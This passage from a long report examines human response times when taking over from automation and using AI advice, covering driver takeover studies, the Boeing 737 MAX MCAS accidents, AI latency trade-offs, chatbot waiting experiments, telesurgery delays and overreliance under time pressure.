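Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers and found that researchers measure takeover time to different endpoints. Some measure until the driver's hands return to the wheel or press the button for manual driving. Others measure until the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way down. The time to the first touch varies little between situations, perhaps because the movement is partly a reflex. The time to the first deliberate input varies more and is more relevant to safety.

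A driver's response time doesn't show whether they understand the situation. A driver can brake firmly without knowing that a lorry is close behind. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers who had seven seconds to take over from the automation did so in 2.89 seconds on average, yet they had low situation awareness. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Steady steering isn't the same as situation awareness, but the result suggests that recovery can take ten times as long as the first response.

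To learn when drivers understand the traffic around them, researchers have to test them directly. They could stop the simulator at different moments after the takeover request, blank the screens and ask where the other vehicles are and what they are about to do. A hospital could test nurses in much the same way during a simulated emergency, since how soon a nurse acknowledges an AI warning is a poor guide to when she understands the patient's condition.

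### Designing for slow responses

A budget equal to the mean response time is too short for a large share of people. To see how large, suppose that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time has the familiar bell shape. This gives a right-skewed curve with no negative times. Let the median be 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm be 0.5. Any percentile then follows from

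time = 2.5 × e^(0.5z)

where z is the matching value from a standard normal table: 1.645 for the 95th percentile and 2.326 for the 99th. The 95th percentile is 2.5 × e^0.82, or about 5.7 seconds, and the 99th is 2.5 × e^1.16, or about 8.0 seconds. The mean is only 2.8 seconds.

| Time budget | Share of drivers too late |
|---|---|
| 2.8 s (the mean) | 40% |
| 4 s | 17% |
| 5.7 s | 5% |
| 7 s | 2% |
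| 8 s | 1% |
| 10 s | 0.3% |

The numbers are illustrative, but they have some basis in data. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fitted their 520 mean takeover times better than a normal one. In the 14 experiments that reported both a mean and a median, the mean was 1.123 times the median. If individual times are lognormal, that ratio implies a log standard deviation of 0.48, close to the 0.5 used here. The spread of takeover times also rose with the mean (a correlation of 0.82), so a change that slows the average driver will usually slow the slowest drivers by more.

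The right percentile of response time to design for depends on how often people have to respond and what happens when they are late. If a fleet of cars makes 100,000 requests to drivers a day, allowing them the 99th-percentile response time still leaves 1,000 late responses a day. That might be tolerable if each car then pulled over safely, but not if it hit something.

High percentiles are also hard to measure. Many of the takeover experiments had about 20 participants, and a sample of 20 has an 82% chance of including nobody from the slowest 1% of drivers (0.99²⁰). Researchers can estimate the slowest times by fitting a curve, but the curve's assumed shape is least reliable there. The slowest person in real use may also be asleep or ill, and so outside the population the researchers sampled. More participants of the same kind would not fix this, so designers also have to test people in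 the conditions that make them slow.

### Budgets that are too short or too long

A car can give people only as much time to respond as its sensors and maps allow. At 120 km/h it covers 33 metres a second, so giving ten seconds' warning of a stationary obstacle means detecting it 333 metres away. Earlier warnings also rest on weaker evidence, because the system has to predict further ahead whether it will be able to cope.

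According to Liang and colleagues, takeovers improve as the time budget rises above what the driver needs, then get worse once it becomes needlessly long. Drivers who receive a request well before they can see any problem may treat it as a false alarm and ignore it. Recommended budgets in the experiments they review range from 5 to 15 seconds. The mean takeover time is 2.65 seconds, which leaves an average of 6.00 seconds, so most of the recommended budget is for stabilising the car and choosing a manoeuvre.

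The evidence that extra time helps drivers take over is much better than the evidence that too much time does harm. In eight of the 11 experiments that Liang and colleagues list as examples, the researchers recommended the longest time budget they had tested or a longer one, so those experiments cannot show where extra time starts to do harm. Only one of the 11 tested budgets longer than 15 seconds. It tested six, from 3 to 60 seconds, and its researchers judged 10 seconds acceptable because they wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe. In another study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. The best length probably depends on what the driver can usefully do with the time and on whether the driver is told why the request has come so early.

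Another problem with a fixed budget is that seven seconds may be generous for an alert driver on an empty road but too short for someone reading in heavy traffic. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* therefore proposes setting the budget to a predicted takeover time plus a buffer with an upper limit. Sensors in the wheel and pedals can show whether the driver is physically ready, and a camera can show where she is looking. But the car has to predict the takeover time before it issues the request, and an underestimate shortens the budget for a driver who needs more time, so the buffer has to cover prediction errors as well as the manoeuvre.

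### Response times that rules assume

Regulators have settled on very different times for different jobs.

| Setting | Time the rules allow | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 s for a first instruction, 2.5 s for a changed one | Fly the climb or descent shown |
| Test flights with a flight-control malfunction (FAA guidance) | Often 1 s to recognise it and 3 s to react | Correct the fault |
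| Automated lane keeping (UN Regulation 157) | At least 10 s in most cases | Take over the driving |
| Nuclear plant accidents (the 30-minute rule) | 30 min | Diagnose the fault and act |

Response times vary mostly with how much thinking is left to the person. The collision-avoidance system on an airliner tracks nearby aircraft and, when one comes too close, gives the pilot an instruction to climb or descend. Because the system has already chosen the response and pilots practise following it at once, five seconds is a reasonable assumption for their response time. If the system reverses the instruction, the assumed time drops to 2.5 seconds, because the pilot is already alert and the other aircraft is closer.

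UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane on motorways while the driver does something else. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car has to make the request more insistent within four seconds. It normally has to wait at least ten seconds before it starts bringing itself to a stop, although it may start sooner after a severe failure. On the illustrative curve above, 0.3% of drivers would miss a ten-second deadline. When a driver misses it, the car usually slows down in its lane, which is much less serious than carrying on with nobody in control. Ten seconds is still well short of the time the drivers in Merat's study needed to steer steadily.

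Operators in a nuclear control room may face dozens of alarms from a single fault and have to work out which part of the plant has failed. In Germany, the United Kingdom and some other countries, designers have generally had to show that automatic systems can keep the plant safe for the first 30 minutes of an accident without any operator action. The NRC's guidance on fires instead calls for comparing the time crews need in demonstrations with the time available. The 30-minute requirement is simpler to enforce, but demonstrations can reveal that an action takes longer than designers thought.

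The four seconds in the FAA guidance do not fit with the other times, because a malfunction in flight can require as much diagnosis as one in a control room. The guidance sets how long test pilots wait before correcting a fault they have deliberately introduced, so that the test allows for a slower pilot. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the times. The three-second reaction time was already in guidance from 1968 and dates from when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A manufacturer had to justify its assumed recognition time only if it was less than one second.

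### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing relied on the four-second figure when it designed the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when it was already at a steep angle to the airflow. Boeing added control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose back down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS used no machine learning, but it responded to flight conditions automatically, without the crew's approval.

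MCAS also relied on one sensor at a time for the aircraft's angle to the airflow. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight. The pilots could counter this with switches on the control wheel, but if the false reading continued, MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches.

The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees a second, so a pilot who responded within four seconds would have to correct a movement of only 1.1 degrees, which Boeing expected to be easy. A pilot who took ten seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees that MCAS could command in a single activation. Boeing had raised that limit from 0.6 degrees in 2016, when it extended MCAS to lower speeds.

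#### What Boeing assumed and tested

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it by using the controls normally, without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also assumed they would immediately trim the aircraft to relieve the force on the control column, and would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off its electric motor. It therefore rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

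Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots felt the control column grow heavier, saw the nose drop and could see the trim wheel turning beside them. The test did not include the sensor fault that might cause the movement, so it also left out the fault's other effects in the cockpit.

One pilot responded too slowly even without those distractions. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes simulator sessions from 2012. One Boeing test pilot, working closely with a colleague, dealt with a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result catastrophic. An engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the hazard rating, on the assumption that not all pilots would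 recognise the problem fast enough.

Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA. The project's chief engineer said he hadn't known about the result when he approved MCAS. Two test results are far too few to estimate a percentile, but one slow response from a professional test pilot was a strong reason to collect more. In 2016 Boeing also got the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, so most airline pilots didn't know it existed.

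#### What the crews faced

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor on the captain's side, reading about 20 degrees too high. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns that the aircraft is about to stall. The airspeed and altitude displays on the two sides disagreed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser for ten seconds. The pilots countered it, but five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and went on to do so more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but not fully towards the end, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

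A different crew had flown the same aircraft the day before with the same fault. They needed several movements of the stabiliser to notice that the aircraft was repeatedly trimming its nose down, a diagnosis Boeing had expected on the first. The captain switched off the stabiliser motor, then switched it back on. The problem returned almost at once, so he switched the motor off for good. The crew worked through three checklists and landed safely.

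Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Its pilots faced similar warnings, with one sensor reading 59 degrees higher than the other. MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds, and the captain made his first trim input about three seconds after that, or roughly 12 seconds after the movement began. The crew identified the switches that cut power to the stabiliser motor, and flight data suggest that they used them. By then the aircraft was badly out of trim, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, they seem to have turned the motor back on. MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and the aircraft dived.

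All three crews acted against the movement, and by the standards of takeover research they had responded when they first pressed the trim switches. It took longer to find out that a single system was causing the movements and that switching off the motor would stop them. The Ethiopian crew reached the right action, but by then the delay had made the aircraft harder to fly.

#### Several alerts at once

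The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses. One faulty sensor made the control column shake, the speed and altitude readings disagree, and the stabiliser move by itself. Several of these problems had their own checklists, and nothing in the cockpit showed the crew that they shared a cause or which to deal with first. The NTSB cited research in which competing alerts used up people's mental capacity and narrowed their attention. It also compared the accidents with the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, where a series of failure messages didn't help the crew find the underlying fault.

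The same problem can occur on a smaller scale in a hospital ward. A loose sensor might set off an oxygen alarm, a pulse alarm and an AI warning of deterioration, and the nurse would have to work out that all three had the same cause. A test using only the AI warning would underestimate her response time.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing and other manufacturers to reassess designs that assume pilots will respond immediately and correctly, taking account of every alert that might accompany the failure. It also called for validated methods of testing these assumptions, and for cockpit tools that direct pilots to the most urgent action. Such tools would shorten the time pilots spend on diagnosis, as a collision-avoidance instruction does.

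Before the 737 MAX returned to service, regulators required changes to MCAS. FAA (2022) lists the safety issues it addressed, including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the stabiliser. The revised software compares both sensors, acts only once for each steep-angle event, and cannot move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the control column. These changes make a slow diagnosis much less likely to be fatal.

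A 2020 US law also requires manufacturers to use realistic pilot response times, supported by test data or other technical evidence, once the FAA has issued the necessary rules. In GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), an industry working group proposed developing a standard method for measuring these times, with representative pilots and conditions that include surprise. Surprise will be the hardest part to reproduce because a given failure can surprise a pilot only once. Each volunteer therefore supplies a single useful measurement, and estimating even a 99th percentile directly would take several hundred volunteers.

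## How fast an AI system should answer

A slow AI system can cause three problems for its user. Waiting uses up some of the time available for the task. It can also break the user's train of thought, so that she has to find her place again. And if the situation changes in the meantime, the answer may be out of date. A radiologist with an hour to report on a scan can spare 40 seconds, but she may well have started on something else by the time the answer appears. A late warning about an obstacle on a motorway doesn't break the driver's train of thought, but a two-second delay may make it useless.

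Speed has a price too, because a model that reasons for longer or waits for more data is often more accurate.

### When the more accurate system does worse

Suppose a hospital can choose between two AI systems for patients who need treatment within 40 minutes. The faster system warns after 12 minutes and catches 80% of deteriorations. The slower one waits for another set of readings, warns after 21 minutes and catches 95%. Nurses' response times follow the same lognormal distribution for both systems, with a median of 20 minutes and a log standard deviation of 0.4.

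| | Quick system | Slow system |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations caught | 80% | 95% |
| System latency | 12 min | 21 min |
| Time budget | 28 min | 19 min |
| Responses within the time budget | 80% | 45% |
| Patients treated in time | 64% | 43% |

The last row multiplies the share of deteriorations caught by the share of responses in time. Even if the slow system caught every deterioration, only 45% of patients would get treatment in time. With a time window of 60 minutes, the slow system would get 90% of patients treated in time, compared with 79% for the faster system. The two systems perform equally well at about 48.5 minutes, so the hospital can't choose between them without knowing the time window.

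The same numbers give a limit on latency:

longest acceptable system latency = time window − human response time at the chosen percentile

If 80% of responses have to be in time, the system can take up to 40 − 28 = 12 minutes to answer. If 95% have to be, it can take only 40 − 38.6 = 1.4 minutes, because the 95th percentile of the nurses' response times is 38.6 minutes. A system that reads vital signs at intervals could hardly answer that fast, so the hospital would do better to speed up the nurses' response.

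Tests of AI models acting alone show the same trade-off. In the simulated stock trading of *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025), daily returns improved when the researchers made models moderately faster, then fell when further speedups reduced accuracy too much. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) compared models in competitive games and found that the rankings changed markedly between turn-based and real-time play. Long deliberation could be a handicap in real time, but one strong reasoning model still did well because it ran on faster infrastructure. A buyer can therefore sometimes reduce latency without choosing a weaker model.

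### Answers that are out of date

An AI system's answer can become outdated before it appears, and many applications keep using it until the next one arrives. Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, measured this effect in eight simulated scenarios, including one where software must pause a call recorder while a customer reads out card details. Their score is the share of time that the decision in use is correct, averaged over update intervals from 0.5 to 8 seconds.

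A GPT model called Astra decided correctly 99.9% of the time when latency didn't count, but it scored only 49.5% when latency counted. Most of its errors were decisions that had been right a few seconds earlier. Jev, a commercial model that answers in 0.23 seconds, scored 58.5% when latency counted, although it decided correctly only 62.4% of the time when latency didn't count.

For a system that is always right but takes L seconds to answer, Lin and Wang derive a simple formula:

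share of time correct = 1 − (K × L) ÷ H

H is the length of the job in seconds, and K is the number of stretches during which the right decision stays the same. The formula holds if every stretch is longer than L. Suppose an assembly worker needs a new instruction every ten seconds for two minutes, which makes 12 stretches. A system that takes four seconds to answer shows the right instruction for 1 − (12 × 4) ÷ 120 = 60% of the time. If the instruction changed only once a minute, the figure would be 93%.

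The right decision changed about every five seconds at the speed at which Lin and Wang recorded the models, so we can infer little from the models' scores about slower work, such as reviewing a patient's medicines. For fast work, they cite an experiment in which people following step-by-step guidance worked 12% slower when the instructions lagged by 1.65 seconds and 26% slower when they lagged by 3 seconds.

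### The 0.1, 1 and 10 second limits

Software designers commonly use three limits on response time. A response within about 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, one within 1 second does not interrupt the user's train of thought, and after about 10 seconds the user's attention drifts. The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen published these limits in 1993. In *The Need for Speed in AI*, Nielsen (2023) applies them unchanged to AI tools and credits earlier recommendations by Robert Miller, a behavioural scientist at IBM.

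Miller (1968), in *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions*, argued against a single response-time limit for all exchanges. He listed 17 kinds of exchange between a person and a computer and suggested response times for most of them.

| What the person does | Longest wait Miller suggested |
|---|---|
| Presses a key or switch | 0.1 s |
| Turns to the next page of a text | 1 s |
| Looks up a stored record, as a frequent user | 2 s |
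| Asks a question that requires a search across records | 4 s |
| Runs a short program she has just written | 15 s |

Miller reasoned that people hold information in short-term memory until they complete a step. They may forget it if they have to wait mid-step, so delays do less harm after a step is complete. He also expected efficiency to drop suddenly at certain points as delays grew. Once a person's attention has shifted, a ten-second wait may be no better than a one-minute one.

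Miller called his figures "best calculated guesses" and asked for tests with practised users doing real work. His evidence came mostly from research on memory, conditioning and how well people judge short intervals. Nielsen states that the limits come from neuropsychology, which is a stronger claim than Miller made. In a 2017 study described in the Web Performance Calendar, Forch and colleagues measured the shortest mouse delay that people could perceive. Thresholds ranged from 34 to 137 milliseconds and averaged 65. A tenth of a second is the right order of magnitude, but many people notice shorter delays.

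Recent data on chatbots show no sudden drop in follow-up questions at ten seconds. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government site where visitors question two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It looked at answers that took unusually long for their length and model. The average rate of follow-up questions was 23.1%. The rate was about the same across typical waits of 10 to 40 seconds. Compared with the fastest tenth of conversations, it was 0.9 percentage points lower at a typical wait of 55 seconds and 3.6 points lower at 111 seconds.

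These waits lasted until the answer was complete, but visitors could read the text as it appeared, so ten seconds in front of a blank screen may still be too long.

### Controlling something through a delay

A surgeon operating a robot from another city continually moves her hands, watches the result and adjusts. The delay that matters is the time between her movement and when she sees its effect. If the picture lags, she may keep moving after the instrument has reached its target, see the overshoot late and correct too far the other way.

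In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* (2022), Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues had 34 people use a surgical robot on targets that moved from side to side 12 times a minute, to imitate movement inside a patient's body. Moving six rings from one side to the other with both hands took 40.7 seconds without a delay, 47.0 seconds with a delay of 70 milliseconds and 58.7 seconds with a delay of 150 milliseconds. The researchers put the acceptable limit at 100 milliseconds. The accepted delay in earlier studies, which used stationary targets, was 200 to 500 milliseconds.

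The limit of 100 milliseconds is partly a judgement. Participants were already slower at 70 milliseconds, the shortest delay in the experiment, but errors such as dropped objects rose steeply only between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Only five participants had experience of robotic surgery. All participants worked through the delays from shortest to longest, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

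Other researchers propose different limits. Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026), in *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, consider delays under 200 milliseconds ideal and 200 to 320 perhaps manageable, with a substantial loss of precision above 500 to 700. They also argue that claims about telesurgery go beyond the evidence. According to *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model*, there is no consensus on an acceptable delay. The international links in that study had delays of 107 to 132 milliseconds, which exceed Nankaku's limit but are within most of the others.

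In remote driving, the harm from a delay also depends on the car's speed. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) found that a car could take up to 750 milliseconds to carry out a steering command, and considered the system safe below 20 km/h. In 750 milliseconds, a car travels about 4 metres at 20 km/h and about 21 metres at 100 km/h.

Remote operators tolerate a small, steady delay better than a highly variable one, according to earlier work cited in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026). They can presumably learn to allow for a constant delay, but not for one that keeps changing. Engineers therefore need to measure the longest delays as well as the average. They also need to measure delay across the whole loop, because the network may account for only a small part of it. In Nankaku's 70-millisecond condition, the network took 20 milliseconds, and encoding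 and decoding the video took the other 50.

An AI model that needs several seconds to answer is too slow for this kind of control. It could still choose a route or a target while a faster controller steers.

### An experiment on waiting for a chatbot

Most people who use AI for advice or writing have more time than a surgeon or a driver. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, presented at CHI, on how waiting affects them. The researchers randomly assigned 240 US adults who already used AI assistants at least once a month to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of every answer. The rest of the text appeared at the same pace for everyone. All the answers came from GPT-4o.

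About half the participants did creation tasks. They wrote a slogan, proposed activities for distracted school students and filled in the missing middle of an article. The others did advice tasks. They advised a colleague who couldn't concentrate at home, looked for gaps in a memo comparing a promotion with a new job, and improved a reply to a friend who wanted to become an artist. Afterwards, participants rated the assistant's answers on seven-point scales and completed the NASA-TLX.

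The wait made no reliable difference to how many prompts people sent, how often they copied and pasted text, or how they rated their workload. The type of task mattered more, with people sending an average of 6.2 prompts for creation tasks and 5.1 for advice tasks.

The wait did change what people thought of the answers. They rated thoughtfulness at 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. They rated usefulness at 6.19 after 2 seconds and 6.44 after 9. The usefulness rating after 20 seconds didn't differ reliably from either, so only the comparison between 2 and 9 seconds suggests that a longer wait makes answers seem more useful.

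These differences are small, a third of a point or less. Participants had no deadline and nothing to lose from a bad answer, which probably made them more patient than people at work. Tan and colleagues also excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. That margin is only 0.4 seconds in the two-second group, so the rule may have removed more people from that group than from the others.

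### Judging an answer by its speed

Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, but the server was just holding back answers from the same model. A company could exploit this by slowing its system to make it seem more careful. A nurse who believes a lot of thought went into a recommendation might check it less thoroughly, even though its quality hasn't changed.

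Tan's experiment doesn't establish that slower answers make people trust an AI system too much. Ratings of trustworthiness didn't rise reliably with the wait, and the researchers didn't test whether people accepted more wrong answers. They do warn that this may happen with novices, and that users can't check how long a system really needed.

A delay can also reduce trust. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants. In one, people imagined they were sales officers and read forecasts that had supposedly come "immediately" or "after a long pause". They judged slow forecasts from a colleague more accurate than quick ones, but slow forecasts from an algorithm less accurate. Participants took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases, but thought prediction should be easy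 for an algorithm. People also seem to have expectations about response time in conversation, since participants in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) rated virtual characters as less competent when the characters replied more slowly.

Chen and colleagues found a much larger effect from how an answer appeared on screen. To save money, compar:IA sometimes reused a stored answer, which appeared almost at once, while a new answer appeared gradually as the model wrote it. Across 265 texts that received votes both ways, a text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Visitors were also 7 percentage points more likely to call the same text incorrect when it appeared at once.

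But among answers that appeared gradually, slower ones had no detectable advantage. Visitors may have preferred gradual answers because they could watch the work being done, or because the text was easier to read. Part of the penalty came from the comparison with a second answer still appearing beside the first, so a person using a single chatbot might react less strongly.

A user could learn something useful about an answer from a longer wait if the system spent more time on harder cases, but not from a delay that a designer added for effect.

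### Making people wait on purpose

An added delay might still help if people use it to form their own view and then compare it with the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested this idea with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three-quarters of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others had to wait 30 seconds, click a button to see it, or make their own choice first.

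| | Suggestion at once | Wait, click or choose first | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The added steps reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those working without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that the added steps also lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from roughly 72% to 67%. The experiment found no reliable difference between waiting, clicking and choosing first, so it doesn't show the effect of waiting alone.

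People rated the designs with an added step as more complex than those without one (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted these designs slightly less and were less keen to use them, though these two differences weren't reliable. In a job with 100 decisions a day, a 30-second delay on each adds up to 50 minutes.

*A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) found that slowing an algorithm down could help people judge its accuracy. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) used delays selectively, depending on how much the person currently trusted the AI. When trust was high, people saw the prediction but had to wait ten seconds before making a final decision. When trust was low, they saw a ten-second message saying the AI was thinking. The researchers expected each delay to make final decisions more accurate and reduce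 inappropriate reliance. A different pair of adjustments for low and high trust had already produced both benefits in two tasks, but that result doesn't show that delays would do the same.

The message that the AI was thinking was false, because the AI did no extra reasoning. Buçinca's participants saw a similar message, which said that the AI was processing the image. Users who discover that such a message is false may stop believing real progress messages. A designer could create the same pause honestly by asking users for their own estimate and telling them that the AI's answer will appear in ten seconds.

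Extra time doesn't always help. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) found that people who spent longer with a language model's advice didn't necessarily make better use of it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three ways of making them think first failed to reduce bias in psychiatric risk decisions. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) cites research in which early access to a language model supported critical thinking under time pressure but could impair it when people had enough time. Deliberate delay therefore suits decisions with time to spare, such as a parole recommendation, but not a takeover request to a driver, who may have only a few seconds to act.

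### Designing for the wait

An AI system can give a quick provisional answer and follow it with a fuller one. Miller suggested something similar for a question about three products, with the first result after four seconds and the others at four-second intervals. In Lin and Wang's tests, the best system overall combined a fast model with a slower one that corrected it, and scored 69.5%. A slower model's corrections raised one fast model's score from 62.2% to 66.8%. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) investigates how a slow model's reasoning can improve a fast model's decisions without delaying them.

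Lin and Wang scored software that switched to the corrected decision immediately, but a nurse may already have acted on the first one. The display should therefore mark provisional answers clearly and draw the nurse's attention to any correction that changes what she should do. Lin and Wang's software never replaced an answer with one based on older information, which is a sensible rule for any system where answers can arrive out of order.

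A time stamp should show both when the answer was produced and when its data were collected, so that people can judge whether the answer is out of date. A risk score that a nurse sees at 2:12 may use a blood pressure reading from 1:40, which is already 32 minutes old. The system could also remove a recommendation from the screen once its data are too old to support it.

For waits of 2 to 10 seconds, Nielsen recommends a simple sign that the system is working, and for longer waits, a progress bar or a percentage. Without such feedback, people may suspect a fault. One of Tan's participants, who waited 20 seconds for each answer, wondered whether the internet connection had failed. Miller advised that when a wait will exceed about 15 seconds, the system should let people do other work and collect the answer when it suits them. An urgent answer also needs an alert, because the person may no longer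 be looking at the screen.

Finally, designers have to decide what happens when no answer arrives. To a nurse, a system that has failed can look the same as one that has found nothing wrong, since neither raises a warning. The screen should show that there is no current score, and staff should go back to checking the patient themselves, early enough for this to help. In the example with the 40-minute window, the limit was 12 minutes, so by then the nurse needs either a result or a message that none is coming.

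The default action also needs someone who can carry it out. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* describes five remote operations with a delay of about 12 milliseconds. During the first, a local cable disconnected and the remote surgeon's commands stopped reaching the robot. A second surgeon, who was already at the bedside, took over.

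## How time pressure and workload change the use of AI advice

A person who receives advice from an AI system can accept it, check it or ignore it. Accepting is quick and works well when the advice is right. Checking takes time and effort because the person has to look at the evidence herself. Ignoring the advice is quick if she already has a view, but slow if she still has to form one. Accepting AI output that is wrong is called **overreliance**, and rejecting output that is right is called **underreliance**.

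Checking is worthwhile when

chance the advice is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of acting on wrong advice > cost of checking

Suppose an AI system drafts discharge paperwork and one draft in ten contains a mistake. A nurse can find 80% of the mistakes with a four-minute check, and each missed mistake takes an hour to fix later. A check saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes of later work, slightly more than the four minutes it takes, so it is worth doing. If patients are waiting and a minute now matters twice as much as a minute next week, the check counts as eight minutes against the 4.8 it saves, and the nurse does better to skip it.

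Pressure should therefore make people check AI advice less. But a person who skips the check can either accept the advice or ignore it, and she will probably do whichever is quicker. She will tend to accept the advice if she sees it before she has thought about the problem, and to keep her own answer if she has already decided and has five seconds to reconsider.

### Why people accept wrong advice

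Time pressure is only one reason for overreliance, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reviews the others. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence. It leads to omission errors, when people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors, when they act on a wrong suggestion. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information. For example, a person who sees an AI estimate of 60% adjusts away from it, but not far enough.

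People with less experience tend to rely on advice more, as do people who trust the system more than themselves. In a meta-analysis of clinical studies that Rosbach and colleagues cite, wrong advice raised the likelihood of an incorrect judgement by 26%.

Research has mostly linked automation bias to multitasking, which fits the idea that busy people have little capacity left for checking. But researchers have also found it in people with only one task. Some output is hard to verify, and a nurse with a free hour may still have no good way to check a risk score. The experiments below mostly varied deadlines, so they are better evidence about time pressure than about workload.

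### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology staff, 25 of them qualified pathologists. Each person estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI estimate beside each image. In both rounds, half the images had a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working model that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

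The researchers measured reliance by how far each pathologist moved from her first estimate towards the AI's. If her first estimate was 30%, the AI's was 50% and her final estimate was 40%, her reliance would be 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). This difference is small, because when a pathologist and the AI disagreed by 20 percentage points, the countdown would have moved her final estimate only about one point closer to the AI's.

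Moving towards the AI was also partly sensible, because people whose own estimates get worse under time pressure should give more weight to advice that doesn't get worse. Without AI, the average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points under the countdown. With AI, it was 11.7 without the countdown and 12.2 with it.

Average error improved with AI, but some estimates still moved to the wrong side of a threshold that matters to patients. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold can lead to a misleading test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, a pathologist who had been on the right side followed the AI's advice to the wrong side. The advice moved only 29 estimates from the wrong side to the right one. The AI may not have caused all of these changes, because nobody repeated the task without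 it and a pathologist may give a different estimate two weeks later anyway.

The 7% figure also understates the risk from wrong advice, because its denominator includes all the estimates where the AI was right and there was no bad advice to accept. The detection rate would count only the cases where the AI was wrong.

These harmful changes happened equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in each condition. The average error in these cases was larger under the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4), and Rosbach and colleagues suggest that time pressure made the bias more severe. But the errors varied widely and there were only 19 cases in each condition, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

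Time pressure doesn't seem to have made the pathologists less confident. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper that appears to use the same data, they rated their confidence at 3.63 out of 5 with the countdown and 3.65 without it. Each step up the experience scale, for example from 5–10 years to 10–15 years, was associated with a fall of 0.06 in reliance, about as large a difference as the countdown made.

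Rosbach and colleagues point out that a countdown is a rather artificial kind of pressure. Pathologists at work more often have a long queue of cases and have to decide for themselves how much time to give each one.

### Puzzles against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reported a larger effect in a larger experiment. In it, 316 US adults prescribed medicines for imaginary sick aliens, using a set of rules on the screen. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. It gave a short reason that people could check against the rules.

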